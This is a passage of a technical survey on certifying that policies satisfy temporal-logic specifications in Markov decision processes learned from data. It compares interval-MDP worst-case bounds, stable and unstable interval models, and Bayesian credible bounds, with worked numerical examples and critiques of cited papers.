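The printed method gets this classification wrong. It examines only maximal end components and rejects any that contains a state from a set J, which an accepted run may visit only finitely often. Suppose a robot can move freely between two rooms, and the specification is to stay in the first one forever from some point on. The two rooms form a single maximal end component, and the second room is in J, so the method rejects both rooms, although the robot can satisfy the specification with probability 1 by staying in the first. The planner can fix this by removing the J states for each Rabin pair separately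 and looking for end components among the remaining states.

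## Worst-case satisfaction over all models consistent with the data

To certify a policy, a planner computes the policy's satisfaction probability in the least favourable model consistent with the data, whereas the planner of Majumdar and colleagues explores by acting on the most favourable one. With high probability, the true satisfaction probability is at least the worst-case value. The calculation doesn't require knowing a mixing time, recurrence time or p_min, but without such knowledge the certified bound is often 0.

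### From intervals to a certificate

*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) describes the standard construction. An MDP with S states and A actions has S²A possible transitions. The planner computes a confidence interval for each transition's probability, with an error probability of δ/(S²A). By the union bound, all the intervals contain the true probabilities with probability at least 1 − δ. If the planner has no data on a state-action pair, the intervals for that pair run from 0 to 1.

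The result is an *interval MDP*, which stands for every MDP whose transition probabilities lie inside the intervals. A policy's *robust satisfaction value* is its lowest satisfaction probability in any of these MDPs. Researchers usually describe this as a game against an imagined opponent, *nature*, who picks the probabilities. When the specification is to reach a target, the best robust values satisfy

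V(s) = maxₐ min_μ Σ μ(s′) · V(s′), with the sum over next states s′,

where μ ranges over the distributions that the intervals for s and a allow. The minimum is easy to find. Nature first gives each next state its lower limit, then assigns the remaining probability to the next states with the lowest values, up to their upper limits.

For example, suppose an attempt succeeds with probability between 0.5 and 0.7, and that the probabilities of having to start again and of failing for good both lie between 0.1 and 0.3. In the worst case, the probabilities are 0.5 for success, 0.2 for starting again and 0.3 for failure. Then V = 0.5 + 0.2 · V, so the certified bound is 0.625. The midpoints of the intervals give a nominal value of 0.75.

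Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, published robust dynamic programming for rewards in 2005. Wolff, Topcu and Murray extended it to LTL in *Robust Control of Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2011). They combine the uncertain MDP with an automaton and convert the product into a shortest-path problem with random transitions, which robust dynamic programming can solve. According to the 2012 conference version, finding a policy within ε of the best worst-case value takes on the order of log(1/ε) times as long as solving the same problem with known probabilities.

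The worst-case transition probabilities can be fixed once or chosen again at every step. The first version matches a real process with constant probabilities, but dynamic programming solves the second. *Satisfiability Bounds for ω-Regular Properties in Bounded-Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Weininger, Meggendorfer and Křetínský, 2022) shows that both versions give the same best worst-case value for Rabin objectives, and so for LTL, once the product model is built.

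### Choosing the policy on the same data

Whether all the intervals are correct does not depend on the policy. If they are, the real process is one of the models in the interval MDP, and every policy does at least as well there as in its own worst model. The certificates for all policies therefore hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, so the planner can pick the policy with the highest certificate and keep the stated confidence.

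The ten fair coins from the first section show why the union bound is needed. Suppose the planner picks the coin with the most heads in ten tosses and computes a 95 per cent lower bound for that coin alone. The bound exceeds the true value of 0.5 whenever that coin shows nine or ten heads, which happens about 10 per cent of the time. If the planner divides the 5 per cent error probability equally among the ten coins, the bound exceeds 0.5 only when a coin shows ten heads, which happens about 1 per cent of the time.

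The union bound must cover everything the planner could have chosen. Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, learn an interval MDP with 144 states and 8,199 transitions for a car that has to park. They give each interval an error probability of 0.05/10,000 and conclude that the whole model is correct with probability at least 0.95. However, they divide each state into nine cells, compute intervals for 121 control inputs in each cell, and use the same data to choose the inputs, so the bound must cover up to 22.7 million intervals. By Hoeffding's inequality, dividing the 5 per cent among all of them would take only about 1.6 times as many samples for the same width.

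The construction also assumes that the planner does not use the intervals to decide when to stop. Kueffner and colleagues use the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far an average strays from its mean over an endless sequence of trials, to show that intervals whose width shrinks as 1/√n will, with probability 1, miss the true value at some values of n. A stopping rule that depends on the data can stop at one of them.

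### Testing one finished policy

Once the planner has chosen a policy, it can collect new runs of that policy and count the successes. This test needs no model and no union bound over transitions, and it can give a much better certificate.

Suppose a mission has ten stages of 100 steps, and each stage has its own unknown failure probability per step. Ten fresh runs all succeed. Counting each run as one trial gives a lower bound of 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.74 on the success probability at 95 per cent confidence. The same runs contain 1,000 failure-free steps from each stage. With an error probability of 0.005 per stage, the upper limit on each failure probability is about 0.0053, and the resulting lower bound on the probability of surviving all 1,000 steps is only 0.005.

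The loss arises because nature may set all ten failure probabilities to their upper limits at once. In that model, ten runs without a failure would have a probability of about 10⁻²³. The interval MDP still includes this model because each interval constrains only one transition.

The fresh test needs new data, because runs that helped to choose the policy would reintroduce the selection bias from the ten-coin example. If the planner tests several policies to find a better result, δ must be divided among them. The test also requires a time limit or a known recurrence time. A planner can combine the two methods by choosing a policy with the interval MDP and then testing it on fresh runs.

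### Ten thousand visits without an exit

In the exit example, suppose the planner has visited the working state 10,000 times and has seen no exit. Only the upper limit on the exit probability p matters, so the planner can spend the whole 5 per cent on it. The limit is the value of p at which such data would have a probability of 0.05:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.0003.

The worst model in the interval has an exit probability of 0.0003 per step, so the certified probability of surviving 1,000 steps is (1 − 0.0003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74. It is 0.97 for 100 steps and 0.05 for 10,000. The certified probability of surviving forever is 0, no matter how many visits pass without an exit.

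A fresh test would also certify a 0.74 probability of surviving 1,000 steps, since 10,000 visits without an exit amount to ten successful runs. The two methods agree here because only one probability is unknown. The choice of interval matters much more than the choice of method. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 0.012 on p, which lowers that certified probability to about 0.000005.

Extra knowledge changes the certificates as follows.

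| Known in addition to the data | Surviving 1,000 steps | Surviving forever |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.74 | 0 |
| The exit exists | 0.74 | 0 |
| p is either 0 or at least 0.001 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, 0 is the only permitted value in the interval from 0 to 0.0003. If p were 0.001 or more, the probability that all 10,000 visits miss the exit would be at most 0.00005, so this row easily passes the absence test.

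### Stable and unstable intervals

The first two rows of the table have the same certificates but different kinds of interval. If the exit may not exist, the interval for p includes 0 and nature can remove the transition from the graph, whereas nature can only make the transition rare if the exit is known to exist. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) build their theory on this distinction in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*. They call an interval MDP *stable* if the interval for every transition either excludes 0 or contains only 0, and *unstable* otherwise.

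All models in a stable interval MDP have the same support and therefore the same end components. In an unstable one, the end components can depend on nature's choices. Weininger and colleagues give an example in which a run has to reach state q₁ and keep visiting it, but may first land in state q₂. The run reaches q₁ with probability 1 if there is any chance of returning from q₂, but if nature sets that chance to 0, the run gets stuck in q₂ half of the time and the value falls to 0.5.

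Treating an unstable model as stable can produce an invalid certificate. Suppose a system stays in one state until it moves to the goal, and the planner has seen no such move in 10,000 visits. If the planner assumes that the transition exists because the upper limit on its probability is positive, it certifies a value of 1 for F goal, although the goal may be unreachable. The correct certificate is 0. A single observed move to the goal raises it to 1, because that move proves that the transition exists, and the exact lower limit on its probability rises from 0 to 0.000005.

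#### Automata that guess

Many automata for LTL are *nondeterministic*: they sometimes offer several next states, and the planner picks one along with its action. These automata can be much smaller than deterministic ones. In a *good-for-MDPs* automaton, these choices never lower the best satisfaction probability in an MDP. Bahmani and colleagues show that good-for-MDPs automata also work for stable interval MDPs. Unstable interval MDPs need a deterministic automaton or a *good-for-games* automaton, where the planner can make the right choices from the past alone, whatever an opponent does next.

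Suppose an alarm goes off with a probability between 0 and 0.5 at each step and then resets. The specification is that the alarm goes off infinitely often or, from some point on, never again, so every run satisfies it. Suppose also that the automaton makes the planner commit at some point to one of the two cases. Nature then sets the probability to 0 if the planner commits to "infinitely often" and to 0.5 if it commits to "never again". The product therefore has a value of 0, although the true value is 1. In a stable model, the alarm's probability would be known to be positive, and the planner could safely commit to "infinitely often".

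#### Why reaching a winning region is not enough

In an ordinary MDP, planning reduces to reaching states from which the planner can satisfy the specification with probability 1. Bahmani and colleagues show that this reduction fails for unstable models. In their example, the planner chooses action a or b in state v₂. Action b leads to permanent success with probability 1/3 and permanent failure with probability 2/3. After action a, nature can send the run back to v₂, but a run that keeps returning there satisfies the specification. If nature lets the run leave, it succeeds with probability at least 2/3.

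Always choosing *a* therefore guarantees 2/3. But success is guaranteed from only one state, which *b* can reach, and nature can keep a run under *a* away from that state forever. A planner that maximises the chance of reaching it therefore chooses *b* and gets 1/3. This is still a valid lower bound, but it is half the best one, and the planner returns the wrong policy.

#### Algorithms and complexity

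For a stable model, the planner first finds the accepting end components from the graph, as in an ordinary MDP. It then solves a reachability problem in which nature picks the transition probabilities. With a good-for-MDPs automaton, it can find the states whose value is 0 or 1 in time polynomial in the sizes of the model and the automaton.

For an unstable model, Bahmani and colleagues construct a *stochastic parity game*, in which the planner and nature take turns and chance decides the rest. Nature chooses among the corner points of the set of permitted distributions, and there can be exponentially many. With 21 next states whose probabilities all lie between 1/42 and 3/42, there are about 3.9 million. (The paper's example has the wrong denominator, which leaves only 21 corner points.) Finding the states with a value of 0 or 1 is EXPTIME-complete if the specification is a nondeterministic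 automaton, and 2EXPTIME-complete if it is an LTL formula. The lower bounds come from ordinary MDPs, so these classes alone do not show that unstable models are harder. However, the time bound is now exponential in the size of the model as well.

Bahmani and colleagues give two algorithms to compute the values in stable models. Value iteration keeps a lower and an upper value for each state, and shrinks the upper one slightly at every step so that the two meet. The lower value is a valid certificate at any time. Strategy improvement fixes nature's choices, computes the best policy against them, then changes nature's choices to lower that policy's value, and repeats. Its values fall towards the robust value, so stopping early may give a value that is too high.

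They tested both on models of a drone and a space shuttle, with up to 7,200 states and 14.9 million transitions. In a 1,600-state model where the specification was to reach a region infinitely often, strategy improvement converged after about five rounds. Value iteration reached the same value in a similar total running time. Every test model was stable, so the experiments show that the easier case is practical for large models but did not test the harder one.

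### Are learned models naturally stable?

Bahmani and colleagues conclude that interval models from model-based reinforcement learning are naturally stable, because every observed transition has a positive probability in the learned model. This reasoning covers only observed transitions. An unobserved transition gets an interval from 0 to some positive number, unless the planner has other grounds for excluding it. For instance, the intervals of Nazeri and colleagues have a lower limit of 0 whenever no sample supports the transition, and Bahmani and colleagues classify models with such intervals as unstable.

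A learner that treats every unobserved transition as impossible gets a stable model but loses the guarantee. In the exit example, it would certify survival forever even though p may be positive. A learned model can be stable without losing the guarantee if the planner knows the support, or if it knows p_min and has run the absence test, allotting part of its error probability to that test.

The appendix of their paper discusses how to learn the intervals but gives no confidence level or sample size of its own. It states that, for systems with known linear dynamics and unknown noise, every interval is either exactly 0 or excludes 0 once there are enough samples. How many samples are enough depends on the smallest positive transition probability, which the user does not know. For details, the appendix refers to *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions*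 (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2023), which computes the intervals from noise samples at a confidence level the user chooses. The procedure in the appendix also uses the noise-free dynamics to determine which transitions exist, although a strong gust could carry a drone to a region it would never reach under those dynamics.

In the appendix, intervals may include 0 for nonlinear systems with unknown dynamics. The appendix cites Nazeri and colleagues here, so the guarantee for learned models comes from that earlier work. If, with probability 1 − δ, all the intervals are correct, including those that contain only 0, then the robust value is a certified lower bound with the same confidence.

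### When zero lower limits make the certificate vacuous

A certificate can be 0 even when the specification is only to reach a goal safely and the true probability of satisfying it is high. In *Temporal Logic Control for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems Under Unknown Disturbances*, Gracia, Laurenti and colleagues (2024) explain how this happens when a planner divides a continuous space into regions and treats each one as a state. The lower bound on a transition probability is positive only if noise samples carry every point of the starting region into the same target region. This rarely happens when the regions are small, so most lower bounds are 0. But the upper bounds are all at least the Hoeffding width ε, even for transitions to regions on the far side of the space.

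Value iteration starts with a value of 0 everywhere outside the goal. If at least 1/ε regions have a value of 0, the worst-case model can spread all the transition probability over them, and the value of the current region stays at 0 too. In one test, a simulated vehicle had to reach a goal. The test used 59,320 regions, 10 actions, 10 million noise samples and a permitted error probability of 10⁻⁹. If the planner divides this error probability among all possible transitions, ε is about 0.0015, so about 660 regions with a value of 0 are enough to keep the current region's value at 0. Preventing this altogether would take roughly 80 billion samples.

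The results fit this explanation. The gap between the lower and upper bounds on the satisfaction probability averaged 0.87, and going from 1 million to 10 million samples made almost no difference. Smaller regions do not help either, because they give nature more regions over which to distribute the probability.

Gracia and colleagues remedy this by adding constraints on nature. The first limits the total probability of all distant regions. The planner uses the samples to estimate a range that contains nearly all the noise, so the vehicle almost certainly lands in a region that noise within this range can reach. With 74,010 regions and 1 million samples, this constraint alone reduced the average gap to 0.166.

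The second constraint gives an interval to each group of neighbouring regions. When a noise sample spreads the vehicle's possible positions over several small regions, those positions may still all lie inside one group, which then gets a positive lower limit. This constraint made almost no difference for the vehicle, but it reduced the gap from 0.164 to 0.033 for a pendulum with a weak motor.

More samples do not make up for regions that are too coarse. Nazeri and colleagues had 200 million samples of their car, but with one cell per region the certificate was still vacuous. Dividing each region into four or nine cells produced useful bounds because the car's possible next positions then covered a smaller area.

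### What is lost by treating transitions as independent

The certified probability of surviving the ten-stage mission fell to 0.005 because the analysis assumed the worst failure probability for each stage separately. If the engineer knows that all ten stages use the same component and have the same failure probability, the planner can pool the data. The 10,000 trials without a failure then give an upper limit of 0.0003 on that probability, and the certified probability of surviving the mission rises to 0.74.

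Schnitzer and colleagues extend this idea to transitions whose probabilities are related but not equal. In their example, a Mars rover communicates over two satellite channels with unknown reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂. The probability of successful communication at each position is a weighted sum of the two, with known weights. An interval for one position therefore restricts θ₁ and θ₂, and through them the probabilities at all other positions. If the data show that both reliabilities lie between 0.8 and 0.9, the probability at a position where the weights are 0.5 each must lie in the same range, even if the rover has never been there. If each position had its own separate interval, the probability at an unvisited position could be anything from 0 to 1.

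The tighter set is harder to use because nature's choice in one state now limits its choices in others. The planner can no longer compute the minimum state by state, and finding the best robust policy is NP-hard in general. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore replace the set with larger ones that are easier to handle, which keeps the certificate valid but loses some of the tightness. The method also relies on the formulas that link the transitions, so the certificate can be wrong if, for example, the channels are less reliable in a dust storm and the model has no term for this.

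Some dependence is lost even with a single unknown probability, because nature can assign the same transition different probabilities at different stages of the specification. Suppose a coin shows heads with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and the specification is heads on the first toss and tails on the second. For any fixed coin, the satisfaction probability is at least 0.4 · 0.6 = 0.24. In the product model, the two tosses happen in different automaton states, so nature can set the probability of heads to 0.4 for the first toss and 0.6 for the second, which gives 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.16. The equivalence that Weininger and colleagues prove does not remove this loss, because they start from the product, where the two tosses are already separate transitions.

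## Bayesian credible bounds on satisfaction

A Bayesian planner weights models by their plausibility, whereas a worst-case bound treats all models consistent with the data alike. The planner starts with a prior distribution over the unknown transition probabilities, updates it with the observed transitions, and derives a probability distribution for the policy's satisfaction probability. The resulting bounds can be much less pessimistic than worst-case bounds, but they depend on the prior, which can determine the satisfaction probability before any data are observed if the specification has no time limit.

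### The Dirichlet posterior

The usual prior for a state-action pair is a *Dirichlet distribution*. If the pair has K possible next states, the distribution has K positive weights α₁, …, α_K, and its density at the transition probabilities p₁, …, p_K is proportional to

p₁^(α₁−1) · … · p_K^(α_K−1).

If next state i then occurs nᵢ times, Bayes' rule multiplies this density by pᵢ^nᵢ for each i. The posterior is also a Dirichlet distribution, with weights αᵢ + nᵢ. The expected probability of next state i is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The prior is uniform when all its weights equal 1. For example, if 3 of 10 attempts succeed and the rest fail, the uniform prior leads to posterior weights of 4 and 8 and an expected success probability of 1/3.

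Planners usually give each state-action pair its own prior and update each prior separately, so the posterior for the whole MDP is the product of the posteriors for the pairs.

### Three numbers from one posterior

Each model assigns a fixed policy one satisfaction probability V, so a posterior over models is also a posterior over V. Three numbers describe it, and they answer different questions:

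- The *posterior mean* is the average of V over the posterior. It is the probability that the next run satisfies the specification, given the prior and the data.
- The *credible lower bound* at 95 per cent is the number that V exceeds with posterior probability 0.95.
- The *threshold probability* is the posterior probability that V is at least some required value, such as 0.9.

In the exit example with a uniform prior on p, the posterior density after 10,000 visits without an exit is 10,001 · (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The probability of surviving 1,000 steps is V = (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, and the posterior probability that V is below v is about v¹⁰. The table gives the three numbers for several horizons.

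| Steps | Posterior mean | 95% credible lower bound | Probability that V ≥ 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99997 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| no limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 1,000 steps, a user who needs a success probability of 0.9 might accept the mean of 0.91, although there is a 35 per cent chance that V is below 0.9. The credible bound of 0.74 agrees with the certified bound from the worst-case calculation because, for this limit, the uniform prior has the same effect as one more visit without an exit.

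The posterior mean of V generally differs from the value of V in the average model. If the exit probability p equals its posterior mean of 1/10,002, the system survives 100,000 steps with probability 0.00005, but the posterior mean of the survival probability is 0.09. The average model leaves out the possibility that p is much smaller than expected, which accounts for nearly all of the posterior mean of V over long horizons. The two values are equal if no run can use an uncertain state-action pair twice.

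### Sampling models and checking each one

For most processes the posterior of V has no simple formula, but a planner can sample from it. The planner draws each transition distribution from its Dirichlet posterior, computes the policy's satisfaction probability in the resulting model, and repeats. The average of the results estimates the posterior mean, the share above a threshold estimates the posterior probability that V exceeds that threshold, and the fifth percentile estimates the 95% lower credible bound.

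Suppose that V is at least 0.9 in all of 299 sampled models. If the threshold probability were below 0.99, this would happen with probability less than 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495. We can therefore conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that the threshold probability is at least 99 per cent. The threshold probability is a posterior probability, and the confidence level reflects only the randomness of the sampling. Sampling more models takes computing time but no new data, so the confidence level is easy to raise. If V is at least 0.9 in all of 1,375 sampled models, the confidence level exceeds 99.9999 per cent.

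*Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) applies this kind of sampling to MDPs whose transition probabilities depend on random parameters. The number of samples it needs does not depend on the number of states or parameters, and several thousand samples gave tight bounds on a large set of benchmarks.

The smallest of 299 sampled values can also serve as a 99 per cent credible bound, but it is looser than necessary. In the exit example with 1,000 steps, it is typically about 0.55, while the exact bound is 0.63. With 10,000 samples, the planner can use the 80th smallest value, which is typically about 0.62. In either case, the planner must check the same policy in every sampled model. If it computed a new best policy for each model, it would bound the best achievable value rather than the value of any policy it could run.

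### Where weighting the models helps

In the rare-exit example, V depends only on the ratio of the two exit probabilities, but separate Hoeffding intervals after 370,000 trials allowed any V between 0 and 1. Suppose the data contain 370 exits of each kind, and the prior is uniform over the three outcomes. The posterior of V depends only on the exit counts and is a beta distribution with parameters 371 and 371. Its 95 per cent credible lower bound is about 0.47, close to the true value of 0.5. The planner can compute this bound without using the fact that only the ratio matters.

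For the ten-stage mission, the Bayesian bound is higher than the interval model's but depends strongly on the prior. After ten successful runs, the interval model certified a success probability of only 0.005, because it allowed all ten failure probabilities to be at their upper limits at once. With a separate uniform prior for each stage, this combination is very improbable, and the 95 per cent credible bound is 0.21. A uniform prior on the success probability of the whole mission would give 0.76 from the same ten runs.

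The gap arises because uniform priors on the stages' failure probabilities imply a far from uniform prior on the whole system's probability of success. Before any data, a uniform prior on a stage's failure probability per step gives an expected chance of 1/101 of surviving its 100 steps. For ten independent stages, the expected chance of success is about 10⁻²⁰. The data from the ten runs have to outweigh this pessimistic prior, which the user probably did not intend. *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters* (2026) studies the related problem of using observations of a whole system when learning the parameters of its Markov chain.

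### Choosing the policy with the best credible bound

A planner can also search for the policy with the highest credible lower bound. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, studied this *percentile criterion* for rewards. Applied to satisfaction probabilities, it chooses a policy π and the largest number y such that

V(π) ≥ y with posterior probability at least 1 − δ.

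Optimising a percentile is NP-hard in general. Ordinary planning can work state by state because averages, unlike percentiles, combine simply across steps. Delage and Mannor therefore optimise an approximation. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the approximation's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√(δN) as the number of observations N grows. The approximate problem is not convex either, but general optimisation methods have found useful solutions.

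Another approach is to construct a set of models that contains the true one with high posterior probability and plan for the worst model in the set, as *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) does. Such a set can be needlessly large. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with one uncertain transition and three outcomes. Two outcomes have a reward of 0.25 and the third has a reward of −1, with posterior weights of 10, 10 and 1. At the 80 per cent level, the worst model in the set gives a lower bound of 0.025 on the expected reward. The credible bound is 0.17 according to the paper, though an exact calculation gives 0.15.

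The reward here depends only on the probability of the third outcome, but the set has to cover the uncertainty about all three. Lobo and colleagues avoid constructing a set by computing, at each state, the average value of the next states in every sampled model and taking a low percentile of these averages. The resulting policy value is still a lower bound on the best value of the percentile criterion if the planner divides δ among the state-action pairs. The proof that the calculation converges relies on discounting, so it does not cover satisfaction probabilities without a time limit.

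### When the prior decides the answer

For G ¬fail without a time limit, V is 1 if p = 0 and 0 otherwise, so its posterior depends only on the probability that p is exactly 0. A Dirichlet prior that includes the exit gives p = 0 a probability of zero, and no data can raise it. Even after a trillion visits without an exit, all three numbers are 0. If the planner instead includes only observed transitions in the prior, and no exit has been observed, the prior rules out the exit and all three numbers are 1.

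With the uniform prior, more data changes the predicted time of failure. After 10,000 visits without an exit, the predicted chance of surviving another 10,001 steps is one half. But if p is 0, the posterior for V stays at the wrong value however much data is collected, even though the posterior for p concentrates ever closer to 0.

The same prior gives very optimistic bounds for specifications that require a rare event. Suppose the system that waits for a move to the goal has been observed for 10,000 visits without making that move. The uniform prior still gives F goal a credible lower bound of 1, because the move has positive probability in almost every model, while the certified bound is 0.

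Some planners give a positive weight to every transition between states. In almost every model, each policy then visits all states infinitely often. Whatever the data and the policy, F goal and G F station therefore have probability 1, and G ¬fail has probability 0 if the model contains a failure state. Only the probabilities of properties that involve order, such as reaching the goal before a trap, still depend on the counts.

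The number of listed transitions also affects the posterior when there is a time limit. Suppose the working state belongs to a 100-state model, each of the 100 possible next states has a prior weight of 1, and leaving the working state counts as failure. After 10,000 visits without an exit, the posterior mean probability of surviving 1,000 steps is below 0.0001, compared with 0.91 when there is only one possible exit. It is so low because the prior weight on each of the 99 exits has the same effect as observing that exit once. If the 99 exits share a total weight of 1, the posterior mean is again 0.91.

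### Credible and frequentist guarantees

A user can allow for p = 0 explicitly. Suppose that, before seeing any data, the user gives "no exit" a probability of one half and otherwise has a uniform prior on p. A series of n visits without an exit is certain if p = 0 and has an average probability of 1/(n + 1) otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of "no exit" is

(n + 1) / (n + 2).

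With this prior, the posterior probability that the exit does not exist reaches 95 per cent after 18 visits without an exit and 99.9 per cent after 1,000. A single observed exit reduces it to 0. The posterior for G ¬fail therefore converges to the true value whether or not the exit exists.

But if p is 0.0001, about 90 per cent of runs of 1,000 visits contain no exit, and after each such run the user is 99.9 per cent sure of a false claim.

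Both percentages are correct. Of 2,002 processes drawn from the prior, about 1,001 have no exit, and all of these produce 1,000 clean visits. Only about one of the other 1,001 does. So 99.9 per cent of the processes with clean data have no exit. Values of p between 0 and 0.0001 hardly affect this count, because the prior gives them a total probability of only 1 in 20,000. A frequentist guarantee has to hold for every value of p separately, including those the prior makes very unlikely.

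The impossibility theorem concerns sample budgets that must work for every process of a given size, which Akshay and colleagues also require in their definition of certificate learning, so it does not apply to guarantees that average over a prior. If a planner has to tell M₁ from M₂ and p has a uniform prior, the average error probability after N samples is 1/(2(N + 1)), so nine samples are enough to reduce it to 0.05.

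That small number is a reason to distrust the prior rather than to stop at nine samples. An engineer who expects rare faults might consider p equally likely to fall in each tenfold range between one in a million and 1. The average error would then fall to 0.05 only after about 165,000 samples. If the same engineer starts with a probability of one half for "no exit", 1,000 clean visits raise it to only 69 per cent, 10,000 raise it to 77 per cent, and reaching 99.9 per cent takes about 3 million. The lower end of this prior, one in a million, has much the same role as an assumed minimum transition probability.

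Defenders of credible bounds can point out that a user has one process and one data set and wants to know how probable success is given these data, whereas a confidence level describes how often a method errs over many hypothetical data sets. They can add that every bound for an unlimited horizon needs an assumption about rare transitions, and that a prior states this assumption openly and in degrees, while p_min imposes a sharp cutoff. Frequentists reply that a wrong prior does the most damage where data cannot correct it. If no exit has been observed, the data give little evidence about whether p is 0 or 0.00001, so the conclusion mostly repeats the prior. They also object that being right on average over hypothetical processes is weak support for a safety claim about a real one.

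With plenty of data, the two kinds of bound usually converge. Lobo and colleagues cite the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, under which the posterior approaches a normal distribution around the observed frequencies if mild conditions hold. The exit example with p = 0 violates these conditions because 0 is at the edge of the range of p, and V is discontinuous there.

Credible bounds need no union bound when the planner uses the data to select a policy or to decide when to stop, because the posterior already conditions on everything observed. But if the prior is wrong, the lower bound can often be too high, as the ten fair coins show. With a uniform prior for each coin, the 95 per cent credible lower bound for the coin with the most heads exceeds its true value of 0.5 whenever that coin shows eight or more heads in ten tosses, which happens 43 per cent of the time. With prior weights of 100 for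 heads and 100 for tails, which suit ordinary coins much better, even ten heads give a bound of only about 0.47.

The disagreement largely disappears if the models are actually drawn from a distribution that the planner can sample. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, consider a drone that meets different wind conditions each day. They train a policy on 300 sampled environments and test it on another 300. For each test environment, they learn an interval model from runs and compute the policy's certified lower bound. They use the lowest of the 300 bounds as the guarantee.

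For the drone, this guarantee was a success probability of 0.71. With 99 per cent confidence, the policy does worse than that in at most 2.7 per cent of new environments, and the observed share was 0.3 per cent. If the 300 environments were known exactly, the limit would be about 1.5 per cent. The difference arises because they must be learned from runs. The method requires no prior, but it assumes that future days come from the same distribution as the test days. It also uses the corrected Wilson interval, so the stated confidence may be too high.

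### Checking a threshold with little data

*Automated Experiment Design for Data-Efficient Verification of Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Polgreen, Wijesuriya and colleagues, 2017) computes the threshold probability for partly known systems, in which some transition probabilities are fixed and the others are linear functions of a few unknown parameters. A model checker first finds the *feasible set* of parameter values for which the system meets the threshold. The planner then collects runs and updates a Dirichlet distribution for each parameter. It calculates its *confidence*, the posterior probability of the feasible set, by sampling.

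This confidence covers every policy, because a parameter value is feasible only if even the worst policy meets the threshold. The planner can therefore choose actions solely for the information they provide.

The method chooses policies for collecting data by using the expected transition counts to predict the confidence C that each memoryless policy would produce. It then picks the policy whose predicted C is furthest from 0.5. This rule is a heuristic. By the laws of probability, the expected value of C after new data equals its present value. The method predicts a gain because it treats the average of the possible outcomes as certain to occur.

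The main test used a six-state model in which the system met its specification if a parameter θ lay between 0.369 and 0.75. Under the uniform prior, this range has a probability of 0.381. With ten runs of two or ten steps each, the designed experiments led to smaller errors in C than random choices of actions, except near the edges of the range. *Data-efficient Bayesian verification of parametric Markov chains* (2016), an earlier paper by the same group, reports that the Bayesian method needed a tenth as much data as standard statistical model checking for the same confidence.

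Near an edge, longer runs could increase the error. At θ = 0.4, it was larger with runs of ten steps than with runs of two. More data narrow the posterior, so a small sampling error can move most of it to the wrong side of 0.369. By a normal approximation, it takes about 2,700 observations of this parameter for C to exceed 0.95 in 95 per cent of data sets. At θ = 0.369, C tends to average around 0.5, however much data the planner collects.

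Evaluating every memoryless policy soon becomes impractical. Wijesuriya and Abate (2019), in *Bayes-Adaptive Planning for Data-Efficient Verification of Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, instead use simulated runs to learn which action is most informative given the current counts. On a consensus protocol with 4,112 states and 7,692 transitions, with ten runs of ten steps, their method gave smaller errors than choosing actions at random. The 2017 method ran out of memory and timed out after an hour.

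A hundred steps can be enough for a model with 4,112 states only because it has two unknown parameters, which had the same value in the test. The designers had to know everything else about the model, including which transitions exist. This knowledge also lets the method learn from runs too short to test the specification directly. In a building-control example, five-step runs helped assess a 20-step specification because they gave information about the parameters, which the model checker used to calculate the probability of satisfying the specification.

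### Using a range of priors

If no single prior is convincing, a planner can use a set of priors. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) gives each transition a range of prior probabilities and a range of prior strengths, measured in imaginary observations. The method updates the ends of the probability range with the data and computes the worst case over the resulting interval model. In the paper's experiments, the prior probabilities ranged from 0.0001 to 0.9999 and the strengths from 5 to 10 observations.

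For the exit example, one update with 10,000 visits and no observed exit narrows the range for p to between 0.00000005 and 0.0005. The worst-case probability of surviving 1,000 steps is then 0.61. Without a time limit it is 0, because the lower end of the range always stays positive. Suilen and colleagues assume that the planner knows which transitions exist, so their method does not address whether an exit exists.

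If new data conflict with the current range, the method weakens the prior, which can widen the range again. This helps when the process changes. In a test that swapped the transition probabilities of a 30-state chain, only this method found the optimal policy both before and after the swap. It was also the first to find an optimal policy in all the test environments with fixed probabilities, and its worst-case values were usually below the policies' true values.

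These ranges are not credible or confidence intervals, and they become less reliable as data accumulate. Their width shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the typical error of an observed frequency shrinks only as 1/√n. For a fair coin, the range after one update contains the true probability of 0.5 about 63 per cent of the time with 100 tosses, but only 7 per cent of the time with 10,000. The good experimental results therefore do not show that the worst-case value is a valid bound.

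### Planning with the posterior

A planner can also account for what it will learn during a run. A *Bayes-adaptive MDP* does this by adding the current belief to the state. A Dirichlet belief consists of the transition counts. Each next state has its expected probability under the current counts, and the observed transition then updates the counts.

In the exit example, after 10,000 clean visits, the probability of an exit is 1/10,002 at the next step, 1/10,003 at the step after that if the system survives, and so on. Multiplying the survival probabilities over 1,000 steps gives the posterior mean, 10,001/11,001 ≈ 0.91. An optimal policy in a Bayes-adaptive MDP therefore maximises the posterior mean, including the benefit of anything learned on the way, and can differ from the policy with the highest credible bound.

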